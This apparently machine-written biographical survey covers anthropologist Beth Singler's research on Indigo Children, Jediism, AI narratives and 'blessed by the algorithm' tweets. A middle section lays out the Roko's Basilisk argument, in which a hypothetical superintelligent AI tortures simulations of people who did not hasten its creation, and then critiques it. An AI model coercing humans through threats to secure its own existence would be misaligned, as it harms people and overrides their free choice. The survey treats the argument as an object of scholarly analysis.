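# Beth Singler's academic career, from Cambridge to Digital Religion(s) at Zurich

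## Graduate study at Cambridge and the Indigo Children research, 2010 to 2016

Beth Singler is a British anthropologist of religion who studies how people think and talk about artificial intelligence (AI), and how much religion that talk contains. She has worked at the University of Zurich since 2022. She started studying AI fairly late, in 2016. Before that, she spent about five years researching a New Age belief about psychic children, and in that research she first tried many of the methods she has since used to study AI.

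Singler's CV and the University of Zurich's *Beth Singler, Prof. Dr* page give the same dates for her posts. Her associate fellowship at the Leverhulme Centre, a Cambridge research centre on AI, appears on the Zurich page but not in the CV's list of employment.

| Years | Degree or post | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2002 | First degree, Theology and Religious Studies | Pembroke College, Cambridge |
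| 2002–2010 | Freelance script editor and temporary office worker | London |
| 2010–2011 | MPhil, Theology and Religious Studies | Pembroke College, Cambridge |
| 2011–2016 | PhD, Theology and Religious Studies | Pembroke College, Cambridge |
| 2012–2022 | Affiliated supervisor and lecturer | Faculty of Divinity, Cambridge |
| 2016–2018 | Research associate | Faraday Institute for Science and Religion, Cambridge |
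| 2016– | Associate fellow | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge |
| 2018–2022 | Junior research fellow in AI; from 2020 also director of studies in theology | Homerton College, Cambridge |
| 2022– | Assistant professor in Digital Religion(s) | University of Zurich |
| 2023– | Co-lead, Media Existential Encounters and Evolving Technology Lab | University of Zurich |
| 2025– | Principal investigator and co-director, research priority programme Digital Religion(s) | University of Zurich |

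Anthropologists of religion study what religious people do, say and believe, usually by spending a long time with them. They do not judge whether the beliefs are true, an approach called methodological agnosticism. Singler described her own version in a University of Cambridge feature on her work, saying that she was in a sense the "anti-Dawkins". The biologist Richard Dawkins thinks all religion is irrational, whereas she thinks religious movements are all "equally rational" as responses to people's hopes and to social pressure. This is a fairly strong claim about religion, while agnosticism would only require her to withhold judgment. Most of her fieldwork is digital ethnography, which means that she observes, and sometimes takes part in, online places such as forums and social media. In these years she studied new religious movements, which are religious groups or currents of recent origin.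 Scholars prefer this term to "cult", which is pejorative.

Singler's Cambridge theses all examined how people create religions or spiritual identities. As an undergraduate she wrote about modern pagan witchcraft under the heading "Inventing Religion". After eight years of script work in London, she returned for an MPhil, a one-year master's degree, and wrote "Creating Religion" about the pro-ana movement, whose members gather online around anorexia. She interpreted them as creating a religion. Her doctorate, supervised by the anthropologist of religion Timothy Jenkins, was about the Indigo Children, people who had put together a spiritual identity largely from paperbacks and web forums.

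That doctorate, like her other two degrees, is in Theology and Religious Studies, though people often describe it as one in social anthropology. The mistake is understandable, because Singler has called herself an anthropologist since she was a student, and the title fairly describes how she works. The author's note to Singler (2014), *How Can You Research It All?*, describes her as a PhD student "specializing in the social anthropological study" of new religious movements (NRMs) online. On her own blog, in *Ch-Ch-Changes!*, she called herself "a social anthropologist of NRMs".

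### What believers mean by an Indigo Child

Believers see Indigo Children as an unusually psychic, sensitive and technically inventive generation, born to help bring about a spiritual awakening. The name refers to the colour of their aura, a glow that some psychics say they can see around a person. In *My Brother, the Insect* (2015), an article on her fieldwork, Singler traces the idea to the psychic Nancy Ann Tappe, who wrote that she began to notice children with a new aura colour in the late 1970s. Tappe believed that each colour marked a "life-mission" and that the older colours had died out as humanity rose to higher stages of consciousness.

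Much of the Indigo belief came from earlier sources. The link between indigo, the "third eye" and psychic power goes back to Charles Leadbeater, a clairvoyant in the occult movement of Theosophy. The idea of humanity advancing through successive spiritual generations draws on Helena Blavatsky, Theosophy's best-known founder, and the American psychic Edgar Cayce. Singler stresses this ancestry in *An Indigo prophecy of the New Age*, a chapter of the book based on her thesis, where she argues that both scholars and believers are wrong to treat the Indigo Child as new.

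The idea spread further with a 1999 book by Lee Carroll and Jan Tober, who both claimed access to spiritual realms. They presented the Indigo Child as a new kind of problem for parents, one that other child therapists could not fully understand without such access. They interpreted a child's social and medical difficulties as signs of its Indigo nature. Later writers added card sets, courses and further types: Crystal Children, Rainbow Children, and Starseeds, who are said to come from other worlds.

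### Three years of fieldwork

Singler describes Indigos as a community with ideological but not geographical boundaries, whose members often find that nobody around them shares their interest. She therefore studied them both online and in person between October 2011 and October 2014. She read and posted on Indigosociety.com, joined Facebook groups, ran an online survey and asked publicly for interviews, which she held in person or over Skype. She also followed hashtags such as #indigochildren, reasoning that people who tag a post with a religion's name may be affiliating themselves with it. Offline, she attended a Crystal Children discussion group in London, a lecture on "AuraTransformation", and an event with several hundred people at which she called on the Archangel Michael for protection. She also had her fortune read and her chakras opened. Her informants diagnosed her as an Indigo and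 told her that writing the thesis was her life-mission.

Singler told the Indigos in return that she was agnostic and had once worked in a New Age shop. One Indigo had asked her not to write them all off as "a bunch of whackos". Her candour probably got her interviews that a more reserved researcher would have missed, and it also brought her close to the people she was describing. She reports that she had no supernatural experiences during the three years, and she did not adopt the Indigo identity.

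Singler's blog shows more clearly than her articles how she gathered her material. In *Sex (Got Your Attention) with 'Mystery Relatives'* she describes trying free-listing, a technique in which people write down whatever a word brings to mind, at a "Mind Body Spirit Fayre" in King's Lynn, Norfolk. She handed out forms with four terms on them (New Age, Spiritual, Indigo Children and Parenting) and got twenty-three back. The most common responses to "New Age" were "Hippy" and "Music", but visitors whom any textbook would class as New Agers also wrote "Rubbish", "Silly" and "False". "Indigo Children" drew the fewest answers, and some of those ("Blue", "Moon") were plainly guesses. Singler says the sample is too small for statistics. It was still a useful check, because someone who talked only to Indigos might easily conclude that the idea was spreading throughout the New Age world, when hardly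 anyone in King's Lynn had heard of it. At that point she had done five of the roughly forty interviews her supervisor wanted.

Through the hashtags, Singler unexpectedly found Indigo ideas in experimental hip-hop from Brooklyn. Artists there combined the third eye and "awakening" with themes from the Nation of Islam, and the duo The Underachievers called their debut release *Indigoism*. She would probably have missed this if she had studied only the London groups and the main forum.

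### Illness, diagnosis and a new name

Singler's interviews mainly showed her how hard it was to stay neutral. Anthropologists are used to listening calmly to people who talk to spirits, but she found this harder when the supernatural being was alive, and harder still when it was the interviewee. A man she calls Julian described a spiritual bond with an insect and a telepathic apprenticeship to a living "warlock" in South Africa. Sally said that a former employer had threatened her through her fridge, and volunteered that doctors had tested her for schizophrenia. Emma believed that her daughters were a Rainbow Child and a Starseed. One survey respondent claimed to be a Prince of Saturn and future Master of the Universe. The survey was anonymous, so Singler could not tell whether this answer was a joke, and she counts it as sincere.

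Her solution was to compare becoming an Indigo with spirit possession, as anthropologists have recorded it in many cultures. Possession usually begins with an illness or other affliction that cuts the sufferer off from ordinary social life. A healer then names the spirit responsible and can drive it out, or the sufferer can accept it as a calling and see the illness in hindsight as a mark of favour. Singler's informants told stories in much the same order. Many dated their awakening to an illness or an accident, several had diagnoses of autism or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and they had often felt like aliens. They then learned the name "Indigo" from another Indigo, an author or an online quiz, and it made sense of their earlier troubles. The American actress Jenny McCarthy heard it from a stranger in a Los Angeles street.

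In *Diagnosis and healing*, another chapter of the book, Singler argues that the diagnosis itself heals. Some Indigos believe their awakening cured them physically. Others still have their symptoms but think differently about them, reasoning that an Indigo who is here to overturn a restrictive society would not fit into it.

The comparison with possession matches the order of events and explains how a web quiz can take the place of a healer. It fits less well with the nature of possession, because a possessing spirit comes from outside, whereas Indigos believe that they were born as they are. Singler writes of the good Indigo spirit "that they possess", which has the person possessing the spirit rather than the spirit possessing the person. She concedes that her informants use the word "possession" only in a bad sense. The sequence of having a problem, getting a name for it and feeling relief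 may also be too common to prove much, since it can happen without spirits, as when an adult learns at forty that she is autistic.

In *Big Bad Pharma* (2015), Singler observes that scholars of the New Age had attended mostly to its hope and utopianism, and she turns to its conspiracy stories about medicine. Some Indigos suspected that drug companies had made up ADHD and autism. An adult who decides that her diagnosis is really a gift takes the risk herself, but a parent who decides this about a child puts the child at risk. Methodological agnosticism has a drawback here, because a researcher who declines to say whether the belief is true also makes it difficult to say whether the child is worse off. Singler would presumably reply that her job was to understand why the idea appeals to people, and that calling them ill or gullible explains very little. Her interviews support at least the second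 point.

### Jediism and the census

Before the 2001 census, a chain email urged people to give their religion as "Jedi", after the warrior monks of the *Star Wars* films. In Britain, 390,127 people did so, about 0.7% of the population. In 2011, 176,632 did. Statisticians classified them all as having "no religion", which was surely right for most of them. But a minority do practise Jediism as a religion, borrowing from Daoism, Buddhism and Catholicism to fill the gaps left by the films. Singler estimated the vocal British community at about 2,000 people.

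In *SEE MOM IT IS REAL* (2014), Singler uses the census emails and later discussions of Jediism on Twitter and forum boards to dispute the idea that an openly invented religion cannot appeal to tradition to persuade people it is real. Discussions of how such religions gain acceptance usually start with the German sociologist Max Weber, who held that people accept authority as legitimate because it follows from proper rules and offices, because things have always been done that way, or because a leader seems to have extraordinary gifts. The religion scholar James R. Lewis turned these grounds into strategies that new religions use to win acceptance, namely appeals to rationality, to tradition and to charisma.

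She argues that tradition can snowball online. People send a joke email, the census records a large number of Jedi, and politicians then mention the number. During debates on the bill that became the Racial and Religious Hatred Act, Jedi Knights came up as a belief that the law might have to take into account. Tax rules and decisions on charitable status add further official comment. Believers can then cite all of it as proof that Jediism is a "really real" religion, even where the comment was dismissive, because Parliament or a tax office still considered Jediism before turning it down. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *JEDI COMMUNITY TIMELINE* supports the first part of this. Outsiders to the Jedi community started the census campaign, which inspired people to found Jedi churches whose members believed they were following a genuine religion. The campaign also broke up some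 older Jedi groups, whose members disagreed about how to handle the publicity.

Weber would have questioned the word "tradition". Statutes and tax rulings belong to his legal kind of authority, and a ten-year-old email is not what he meant by immemorial custom. If tweets, jokes and Acts of Parliament all count as tradition, it is hard to see what would not. The best defence is that Singler is describing how believers use these things. A Jedi who cites a parliamentary debate is appealing to a past, as people do with traditions, rather than obeying a rule. That seems right, but it leaves open who is persuaded. Singler makes a good case that the snowball gives committed Jedi something to point to, but a much weaker case that it persuades anyone else.

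Her later work on the Jedi gives the argument some support. In 1999 George Lucas made micro-organisms the true sign of Jedi ability, and after Disney bought his company in 2012, it cut back the official *Star Wars* universe. Singler found that practising Jedi responded to these changes by distancing themselves from the source material and from fans who dress up as Jedi for games. If they can do without the films, they must be relying on something else, plausibly a shared record of their own. She has since applied the same reasoning to people who speak, often in jest, of algorithms as gods.

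Singler's supervisor read her early conference paper on the Jedi and judged it not scholarly enough, closer to an after-dinner talking point. She reported this on her blog with an "ouch" and some sympathy for his view. She thought that researchers of pop-culture religion, like its believers, risk looking trivial however serious they are.

She submitted the thesis in the autumn of 2015, and Routledge published it in 2017 as *The Indigo Children: New Age Experimentation with Self and Science*. The *Journal of the American Academy of Religion* published a four-page review of it, Lewis and Løøv (2020), *The Indigo Children*. Singler had earlier disputed James R. Lewis's scheme in her work on the Jedi, and had taken free-listing from a talk that Margrethe Løøv co-presented. She had changed subject by February 2016, when she started at the Faraday Institute on a project about robots and human identity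 while still waiting for a date for her doctoral examination.

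## The Faraday Institute and the Leverhulme Centre: turning to artificial intelligence, 2016 to 2018

In February 2016 Singler joined "Human Identity in an Age of Nearly Human Machines", one of six research projects in a three-year programme on human flourishing funded by the Templeton World Charity Foundation. John Wyatt and Peter Robinson led the project, according to Theos' *Robots, Humans and the Ethics of AI* (2017), a recording of a public event. Wyatt was a professor of ethics and perinatology at University College London who also lectured on Christian ethics, and Robinson was a computer scientist at Cambridge. Singler was their research associate until October 2018.

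In the Faraday Institute's *Research Project No.14*, the team described humanoid robots as "becoming virtually indistinguishable from human beings", a considerable exaggeration at the time. The Cambridge Computer Laboratory's *Human identity in an age of machines*, which set out their proposal, was more careful. The team wanted to test whether growing contact with intelligent machines was changing what scholars and the public think a human being is. They also asked what such machines mean for the Jewish and Christian belief that God made people in his own image, and how robot companions might affect children, disabled people and the elderly. They planned small group discussions and interviews with academics, which could show how people think about these questions but could hardly show that their thinking had changed.

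Singler's role was to do fieldwork among AI technologists and other experts, survey technical and pop-cultural sources on AI, and make films. Her two main articles from these years draw much more on an online forum, a student conference and Twitter than on laboratory observations.

### Roko's Basilisk and Pascal's wager

Singler's first paper for the project was about LessWrong, an online forum founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its members, often known as rationalists, try to reason better and have long discussed dangers from advanced AI. In July 2010 a member with the username Roko posted an argument there that became known as Roko's Basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance. Singler (2016), in *Don't Read This Post*, summarised it for a conference. With the reasoning filled in, it goes roughly like this:

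1. Someone will eventually build a superintelligent AI that aims at the greatest possible good for humanity.
2. Such an AI would prevent a vast amount of suffering, so every delay in building it is costly. The AI would therefore want people in its past to have hurried.
3. The AI cannot reach back in time to make them hurry. But people today can reason about what it will do, and they might hurry if they expected it to punish them otherwise. Rationalists call this kind of threat "acausal", since nothing actually travels from the future to the past.
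4. The AI therefore has a reason to punish anyone who knew that it was possible and did not help. If they have died by then, it can build perfect simulations of them from their data and torment those.
5. A threat works only on people who know about it, so anyone who reads the argument becomes a target.

Yudkowsky replied within about four hours. He wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and he banned the topic. He did not endorse the argument and said he hoped it was false. The ban stood for more than five years and probably did more to make the basilisk famous than Roko's post did.

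Many people have noticed that the argument resembles Pascal's wager. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is prudent to believe in God even if you doubt that he exists, because a mistaken believer loses little, whereas a mistaken unbeliever loses everything. Both arguments can be put in the same form. Suppose the being exists with probability *p* and would inflict a loss *L* on those who refuse it, while complying means losing *c*. Complying is the better bet whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. If the punishment is eternal, *L* is infinite, and any probability above zero is enough.

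Singler developed the comparison in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, an article that the journal *Implicit Religion* dates to 2017 and her CV to 2018. Implicit religion is Edward Bailey's term for commitments and practices that work like religion even though the people involved call them secular. Singler applies it to the expectation that a superintelligence will arrive with aims of its own. She thinks the case matters because rationalists set reason against religion and look down on "Goddists". In her conference summary, she was more interested in how a forum like LessWrong draws a moral boundary between the religious and the secular than in whether Roko's logic was valid, which she declined to debate. She told the science blog The Last Word on Nothing, in *Who's Afraid of Roko's Basilisk?*, that "this explicitly secular community is adopting religious categories, narratives and tropes."

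The comparison with Pascal's wager fails in several ways. People's bets don't affect whether Pascal's God exists, but Roko's AI will exist only if people build it. They would all be safe if they all ignored the threat, and those who give in to it are helping to build the AI they fear. The basilisk can also threaten only people who have heard of it, whereas Pascal addressed his wager to everyone, because everyone has to live either as if God exists or as if he does not.

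It is also doubtful that the AI would carry out its threat. According to LessWrong's *Roko's Basilisk*, commenters broadly rejected the argument, objecting that such an AI would have no reason to follow through. Once the AI existed, torturing people could not make it exist any sooner. This objection does not apply to a God who punishes out of justice. Both arguments share a weakness, though, because it is easy to imagine a rival being with the opposite preferences, such as an AI that punishes the people who helped to build it. If such a being is possible, the calculation no longer favours complying.

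The commenters were answering Roko rather than Singler, but their answer is also a problem for her argument. Bailey's term covers commitments, and few people on LessWrong seem to have been committed to the basilisk. Her argument is stronger when applied to the wider expectation of a superintelligence, which was common on the forum and on which Yudkowsky based his own research. But a likeness to religion does not prove religious influence, since any argument that combines a very powerful agent with a very large punishment will look like Pascal's. Better evidence of influence is that some members remarked at the time that they had heard this story before, in Sunday school, though this applies to Roko's readers rather than to Roko himself.

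Singler's wording also makes the likeness stronger than it needs to be. She uses "the Singularity" to mean the AI itself, while futurists more often use it to mean a period of runaway technological change. A being that judges people is much more like a god than such a period is.

### Existential hope and existential despair

In 2019 Singler published a comparison of LessWrong with a group of transhumanists, who think people should use technology to overcome present human limits, including ageing and death. She used the transhumanists as an example of existential hope, the expectation that technology will let humanity flourish. LessWrong was her example of existential despair, the expectation that machines will dominate people or wipe them out. She calls her approach an anthropology of anxiety, in which she records incidents of fear, describes their forms and looks for their sources in the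 surrounding culture.

In March 2016, a month into the job, Singler attended a two-day transhumanist conference at an old British university, which she does not name. A philosophical society founded by undergraduates organised it. The society had 681 members on Facebook, and about sixty people were in the room, with men outnumbering women by about four to one. A speaker she calls E, who ran a transhumanist organisation, told the audience they had a duty to phase out suffering in all sentient beings, partly by altering people to be happier from birth. Someone in the audience brought up *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society kept docile with a pleasure drug. E replied that Huxley had described a stagnant society, and that happier people would be more active and more inclined to explore. The discussion moved on to life beyond the Earth, and some of those present seemed to regard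 the Earth as disposable.

Singler interprets this as a Christian apocalypse without God. She draws on the religion scholar Robert Geraci, who uses the term "Apocalyptic AI" for visions of AI that follow the pattern of religious stories about the end and renewal of the world. Early Christians expected God to overthrow their oppressors, make a perfect world and raise the righteous in glorified bodies. The transhumanists expected technology to bring a similar transformation, with new bodies and an end to death.

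During a session for newcomers, Singler suggested to the organisers that their search for one ultimate ground of goodness sounded rather like talk about a god. They strongly denied it. She kept her interpretation, adding that perhaps they were using religious language unconsciously. She may be right, since people often do not know where their ideas come from. But if both agreement and denial support her interpretation, it is hard to see what the organisers could have said that would count against it.

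On LessWrong she mostly "lurked", reading without posting, whereas she had joined in among the Indigos. In the forum's 2016 survey the average age was 28, and 84.2% of those who answered the question on religion had no religious views. Only 29.9% came from families with no religious views, so many had presumably met religious ideas at home, which gives some support to her view that secular people reuse the ideas they grew up with.

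Her main example of despair is again the basilisk, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for hope. She watched the conference herself, but the basilisk thread was more than five years old when she began studying it, and she had to use copies of the deleted post. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* cites a copy on RationalWiki, a site critical of the forum. The claim that the post harmed readers comes from a remark by Yudkowsky that gives no numbers or names.

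Singler found more recent material on Twitter. In October 2018 Boston Dynamics released a video of its humanoid robot Atlas leaping over obstacles, and people responded with jokes, memes, references to the *Terminator* films and some apparently sincere fear. The same event could also give some people hope and others despair. While Singler was at the conference, the program AlphaGo was beating the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. One speaker was delighted to have won a bet on when this would happen. A Twitter user who had watched a whole game to see how smart the program was said they were now scared.

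To explain the fear, Singler adapts the anthropologist Mary Douglas's description of dirt as "matter out of place", such as garden soil on a carpet. Singler suggests that AI frightens people as "mind out of place", because they perceive a mind where they do not expect one. The basilisk would be an extreme case, a mind that affects people now although it does not exist yet. This explains the reaction to Atlas quite well, but it explains fear of the basilisk less well, since a reader who accepted Roko's argument would be afraid of eternal torture whether or not the mind seemed out of place.

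Singler concludes that both groups resemble prophets because they criticise the present, foretell a future and call on people to act. The hope also depends on anxiety, since E's programme started from how much people suffer now. Her examples of action include effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time. Many of its members pledge a tenth of their income, which she compares to a tithe. She adds that effective altruists who expect a superintelligence to be the best source of human flourishing would logically fund its creation. The link to the basilisk is loose, because the pledge commits people to whichever organisations do the most good and does not mention AI. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute was trying to ensure that a future AI would share human values, which is a different aim from hastening its creation.

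Scientists have told Singler that her samples are too small to show anything. She recalled the complaint in an interview, Singler and Cotter (2020), *Artificial Intelligence and Religion*: "you've spoken to like five people about this." She answered that she does not do big-data research. She looks for moments when the "entanglements" of religion and AI, her word for how each shapes the other, are especially clear.

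One conference is enough to show that some avowed atheists describe the future in ways a student of religion will recognise, and close description shows how they do it. It cannot show how common this is, or whether atheists who care about AI do it more than those who care about, say, climate change. The contrast between the two groups is weaker still, because Singler chose each to illustrate a mood. Transhumanist ideas were also common on LessWrong, and someone looking for hope there would have found it.

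### The Leverhulme Centre

From 2016 Singler was also an associate fellow of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where she worked on two research projects about stories and a series of workshops with religious leaders. The first project, AI Narratives, was a collaboration with the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, which published a report on the subject in 2018. The researchers studied how fiction and the press portray AI and how this affects public debate and policy. Sarah Dillon, who also worked on the project, thought malevolent machines were a distraction from the real dangers, which were incompetent systems and systems whose values did not match society's. Another colleague, Kanta Dihal, worked on Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which people still cite as a model for regulation, although Asimov's stories are usually about how the laws go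 wrong.

Most of this material came from the English-speaking West. The Global AI Narratives project extended the work beyond it through workshops in different places. Singler lists herself as the project's co-investigator from September 2018 to June 2019 and as a co-author of the grant application, which won £300,000 from the Templeton World Charity Foundation and Google DeepMind. DeepMind builds AI, so it has an obvious interest in the stories people tell about the technology, though its money need not have affected the findings.

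Singler co-founded the Faith and AI project in May 2017. Until June 2019, it brought leaders from various faiths to St George's House, at Windsor Castle, to discuss the ethics of AI and its effects on society. The organisers thought that debates about AI often left out religious communities and, with them, a large part of many people's moral outlook. The project had a more practical aim than her articles, in which she mostly looked for religion among people who said they had none.

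Her fellowship at the Centre most likely lapsed, in practice if not formally, around the time she left Cambridge. Her Zurich profile lists the association with no end date, but her CV of May 2026 omits it, even from the list of fellowships and memberships. That list includes an associate fellowship at Homerton College since December 2022, so the CV does not simply leave out her old Cambridge ties. The Centre still has a page calling her an associate fellow, but the page also gives her Homerton research post as current, and that post ended in September 2022. The last dated work for the Centre in her CV finished in June 2019.

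### The films and the House of Lords

At the Faraday Institute, Singler used her earlier experience of script work to make four short documentaries about AI and robots, based on interviews with theologians, philosophers and others. A scheme backed by the Wellcome Trust gave her £4,000 for the first, *Pain in the Machine*, in April 2016. In November 2017 the film won the Arts and Humanities Research Council's award for best research film of the year, which came with £2,000 towards her next film. Singler has said that the question of whether anyone should build machines that can feel pain, if that only adds to the suffering in the world, kept coming up while she was making *Pain in the Machine*.

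Singler's CV says that she gave evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on AI in November 2017, and that the committee cited her research and films. The committee's report, *AI in the UK* (2018), supports this, though the occasion was less formal than a hearing at Westminster. On 16 November 2017 six members of the committee visited Cambridge and ended their day at the Leverhulme Centre, where Dillon, Dihal and Singler each spoke about AI Narratives. Singler spoke last, about her films, which she and her team had made to provoke debate.

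She told the members that a survey accompanied each film and gave her team figures on public opinion. The surveys can show what an interested audience thinks after watching, but they are a poor guide to public opinion, because people who choose to watch a documentary about robots and pain are probably more interested in the subject than most, and they answer just after hearing the film's experts discuss it.

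The committee described three of the films as already released: *Pain in the Machine*, *Good in the Machine* and *Ghost in the Machine*. That cannot be quite right, because Singler's 2023 CV lists *Ghost in the Machine* as the final film of the series, completed at Homerton College, where she did not start until October 2018.

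## Homerton College and the study of algorithms as gods, 2018 to 2022

In October 2018 Singler became a junior research fellow in artificial intelligence at Homerton, a Cambridge college. Oxford and Cambridge colleges offer these fixed-term posts to researchers early in their careers, usually soon after the doctorate, to give them a few years for their own research with little compulsory teaching. According to Homerton College's *Professor Beth Singler*, she studied the social, ethical, philosophical and religious implications of AI and robotics. She also gave public talks at places such as the Barbican and the Edinburgh Science Festival. From 2020 she was also the college's director of studies in theology, a role that involves overseeing the subject's undergraduates and arranging their small-group teaching.

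### Blessed by the algorithm

On social media, "the algorithm" usually means the software that decides which posts, videos or songs each person sees. While studying how people on Twitter talked about AI, Singler noticed that some said they had been "blessed by the algorithm". In *Blessed by the algorithm* (2020), an article in the journal *AI & Society*, she asked what they meant.

She searched for the phrase with Tweetdeck, a tool for viewing Twitter, and found 181 tweets dated between 7 September 2014 and 9 October 2019. She sorted them by hand into seven types, and 19 tweets fit more than one.

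| Type of tweet | Number | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure of the user's own content | 31 | A video reaches 10,000 views |
| Quality of recommendations | 19 | Spotify picks good songs |
| Gig work | 33 | A driver has a good day |
| Abstract | 54 | "Today, I have been blessed by the algorithm" |
| Specific religious elements | 15 | A mock prayer to the algorithm |
| Negative | 7 | A user has not been blessed today |
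| Science fiction | 3 | A joke about killer computers |
| More than one type | 19 | A prayer for an upload to do well |

The earliest tweet sarcastically remarked that the chewing gum brand Trident had a Facebook page and that, because Trident had money, the algorithm would bless its updates. Singler also searched for "cursed by the algorithm" over the same period and found only seven tweets, four of them about content that had done well or badly.

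The most popular tweet came from Keith Coleman, a vice-president at Twitter. In March 2018 he reported overhearing a driver for Lyft, the American ride-hailing company, say, "Today has been great. I've been blessed by the algorithm." Coleman added that he had an "eerie feeling" that people might increasingly describe their days this way. His tweet caused a spike in the use of the phrase that month, and some later tweets replied to it or quoted it. Lyft's software assigns passengers to drivers, who cannot see how it decides. Singler suggests that this secrecy may make drivers feel that the algorithm has a will of its own when they get good jobs. She adds that gig workers, who are paid by the job, and online content creators both have precarious incomes that depend partly on algorithms.

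This is a plausible account of the driver, but the tweets give it little support. Singler says in a footnote that all 33 tweets about gig work were comments on Coleman's, so they record reactions to one remark that a Twitter executive overheard, not the feelings of 33 drivers. One commenter was sure the driver had been joking.

Read in context, most of the abstract tweets, the largest group, were about the same everyday things as the first two types. By Singler's own count, 32 of the 54 were replies to tweets about somebody's content or recommendations. She thinks, however, that the abstract tweets express a general sense of being blessed and leave a lot of room for a religious interpretation. If the mixed tweets are included, 26 of the 181, or about one in seven, had specific religious elements.

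### From jokes to gods

Singler argues that these people talk about an algorithm in ways taken from theism, belief in a god or gods who act in the world, though she does not claim that they worship it. Randall Reed, a religion scholar who disagrees with her about whether a godlike AI is a real danger, had asked how people could "move a god" of this kind. Singler finds several answers in the tweets: you can pay, pray, be virtuous, be lucky, be chosen, or sell your soul. Almost all of these, she says, are familiar ways of gaining a god's favour.

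She then argues that this matters even when people are joking, because parody and metaphor can influence beliefs and help new religious movements form. She had made a similar argument about the Jedi, whose joke census campaign gave later believers something to cite.

The list of answers is weaker evidence than it seems, since people also explain success at work by money, luck, merit and being somebody's favourite. Prayer is more distinctively religious. Singler also emphasises that some users wrote "algorithm gods" in the plural. She suggests that technology may be moving people from a monotheistic culture towards polytheism, because each platform has its own algorithm. A simpler explanation for the plural is that English speakers already joke about the weather gods and the traffic gods, which nobody takes as a sign of polytheism.

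The tweets also don't fully match the article's subject, theistic ideas of AI. Singler uses "AI" and "algorithm" interchangeably because, she says, the public does. Many people probably do, but someone who is pleased with a playlist may not be thinking of a superintelligence.

Singler also uses the tweets to challenge the secularisation thesis, which holds that religion declines as societies become more modern and technically advanced. She argues that if people still talk of gods and blessings when they discuss the newest technology, technology has not driven out religious ways of thinking. She is wary of the idea that AI simply fills a "god-space", because it could support a strict version of the thesis and make religion look like only a response to need.

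Her argument rebuts the expectation that religious language will disappear. But the secularisation thesis is mainly about belief, worship and the authority of churches, and religious language can outlast all of these. For example, "goodbye" comes from "God be with you", but people who say it rarely mean it as a prayer.

There is also experimental evidence that AI can weaken religion. In *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (2023), researchers randomly assigned 1,400 people to read about advances in either AI or other sciences, and found that learning about AI lowered religious conviction. They had wondered whether this might be because people see AI, like God, as operating outside the laws of nature. If so, Singler could be right that people imagine AI as godlike but wrong about secularisation, because a godlike AI might be a rival to God.

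### The Turing Church

Singler compares the tweets with the Turing Church, a small transhumanist movement that she considers explicitly religious, to show where such ideas can lead. Giulio Prisco, one of its founders, set out its ideas in *Tales of the Turing Church* (2018). He expects people to find gods among the stars, build gods, become gods and use advanced technology to resurrect the dead.

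Prisco describes two kinds of God. A "Natural God" would emerge from intelligent life within the universe and gradually gain complete mastery of space and time. A "Sysop God", or systems operator, would be running our universe as a computer simulation. Singler thinks most of the tweets fit the Natural God, since only one user recommended giving thanks to the simulation. Her reading seems a stretch, because software that ranks videos is far from mastering space and time.

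Her contrast between Prisco and the Twitter users is more convincing. Prisco borrows from religion deliberately. He draws on Mormon ideas about humans becoming gods, and suggests using existing religions as "viral vectors" for new spiritual ideas based on science. The Twitter users borrow casually, often as a joke. But the comparison offers no evidence that the jokes helped to produce the church, or that the church helped to produce the jokes. Singler later wrote that she knew of no AI religion that used the phrase, and that any influence between them was conjecture.

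She had already conceded other limits in 2020. The phrase was rare, and she was not trying to prove that it was spreading. Showing that the tweets affected how people talk offline would take a much larger study. She had searched only in English and could not reliably tell where the users lived. These limits are compatible with the modest claim that some people describe good luck online as a god's favour. They are harder to reconcile with her statement that "Our AI gods are, therefore, already here", even though she means that these gods exist in the stories people tell.

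### Four critics and a reply

In 2023 *Debates do NER*, a Brazilian journal of religious studies, published the article in Portuguese with four responses and a reply from Singler. She announced the issue, *Religião e vida digital* (2023), on her blog in *Okay, a little kind of super SUPER excited* (2023). In their introduction, the editors write that she maps the ways in which individuals "believe" the algorithm has blessed them. She had not shown that anyone believed this, and even sympathetic readers can easily present a joke as a sincere belief when summarising her work.

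The most searching criticism came from Marta Kołodziejska, a sociologist at the University of Warsaw. In *Comentário de Kołodziejska a Singler* (2023), she objected that the article barely explained how Singler had designed and grouped her categories, said too little about irony, and left out the conversations that the tweets belonged to. Kołodziejska pointed out that people who find a bargain in a second-hand shop sometimes tweet that the "thrift gods" have blessed them. Hardly any of them can mean it, and she questioned why tweets about the algorithm should be different.

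Singler answered in *AI Gods, Jeans Gods, and Thrift Gods* (2023), which opens with a similar objection from a master's student. The student asked whether anyone would think a person considered jeans a god if they said that your jeans were "really blessing you". Singler replied that we know what jeans do, whereas nobody has settled what AI is. It is at once a thing, a field of research, a future being and a human hope, and she thinks this uncertainty prompts religious language.

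Her answer to the thrift gods was less successful. She called them a weaker counterexample than the jeans, because people have long given luck a religious meaning, and said they fitted a discussion of how theism continues through metaphor. But if so, bargain hunters would be doing the same thing as the people in her study, which makes AI less special.

She tried again with a Zurich colleague in Singler and Eiviler (2025). *Insights from Current Research on the Entanglements of AI and Religion* argues that algorithms, unlike the thrift gods, help decide what happens to people in finance, health care and war. That is a good reason to care more about algorithms, but it does not show that people who say an algorithm has blessed them mean it more religiously, and many of the tweets were about views and playlists.

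Singler accepted that her brief account was a weakness in her method, but said that some tweets had no background to report because people were broadcasting a passing thought. She also pointed out that her own writing and speaking about the phrase had added to its use, so it would be hard to find out whether it was spreading by itself.

Jacob Boss of Indiana University asked whether the tweets showed what the French sociologist Émile Durkheim called collective effervescence, the shared excitement of a group gathered around something sacred. In *Reaching Through the Cloud* (2023), he concluded that they did not, because getting more views or better songs is not communion with a sacred object and the users did not form a community. Singler had wondered whether the self-styled experts who teach people to please the algorithm might be its priests. Boss thought they were closer to Durkheim's magicians,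 who have clients but no church.

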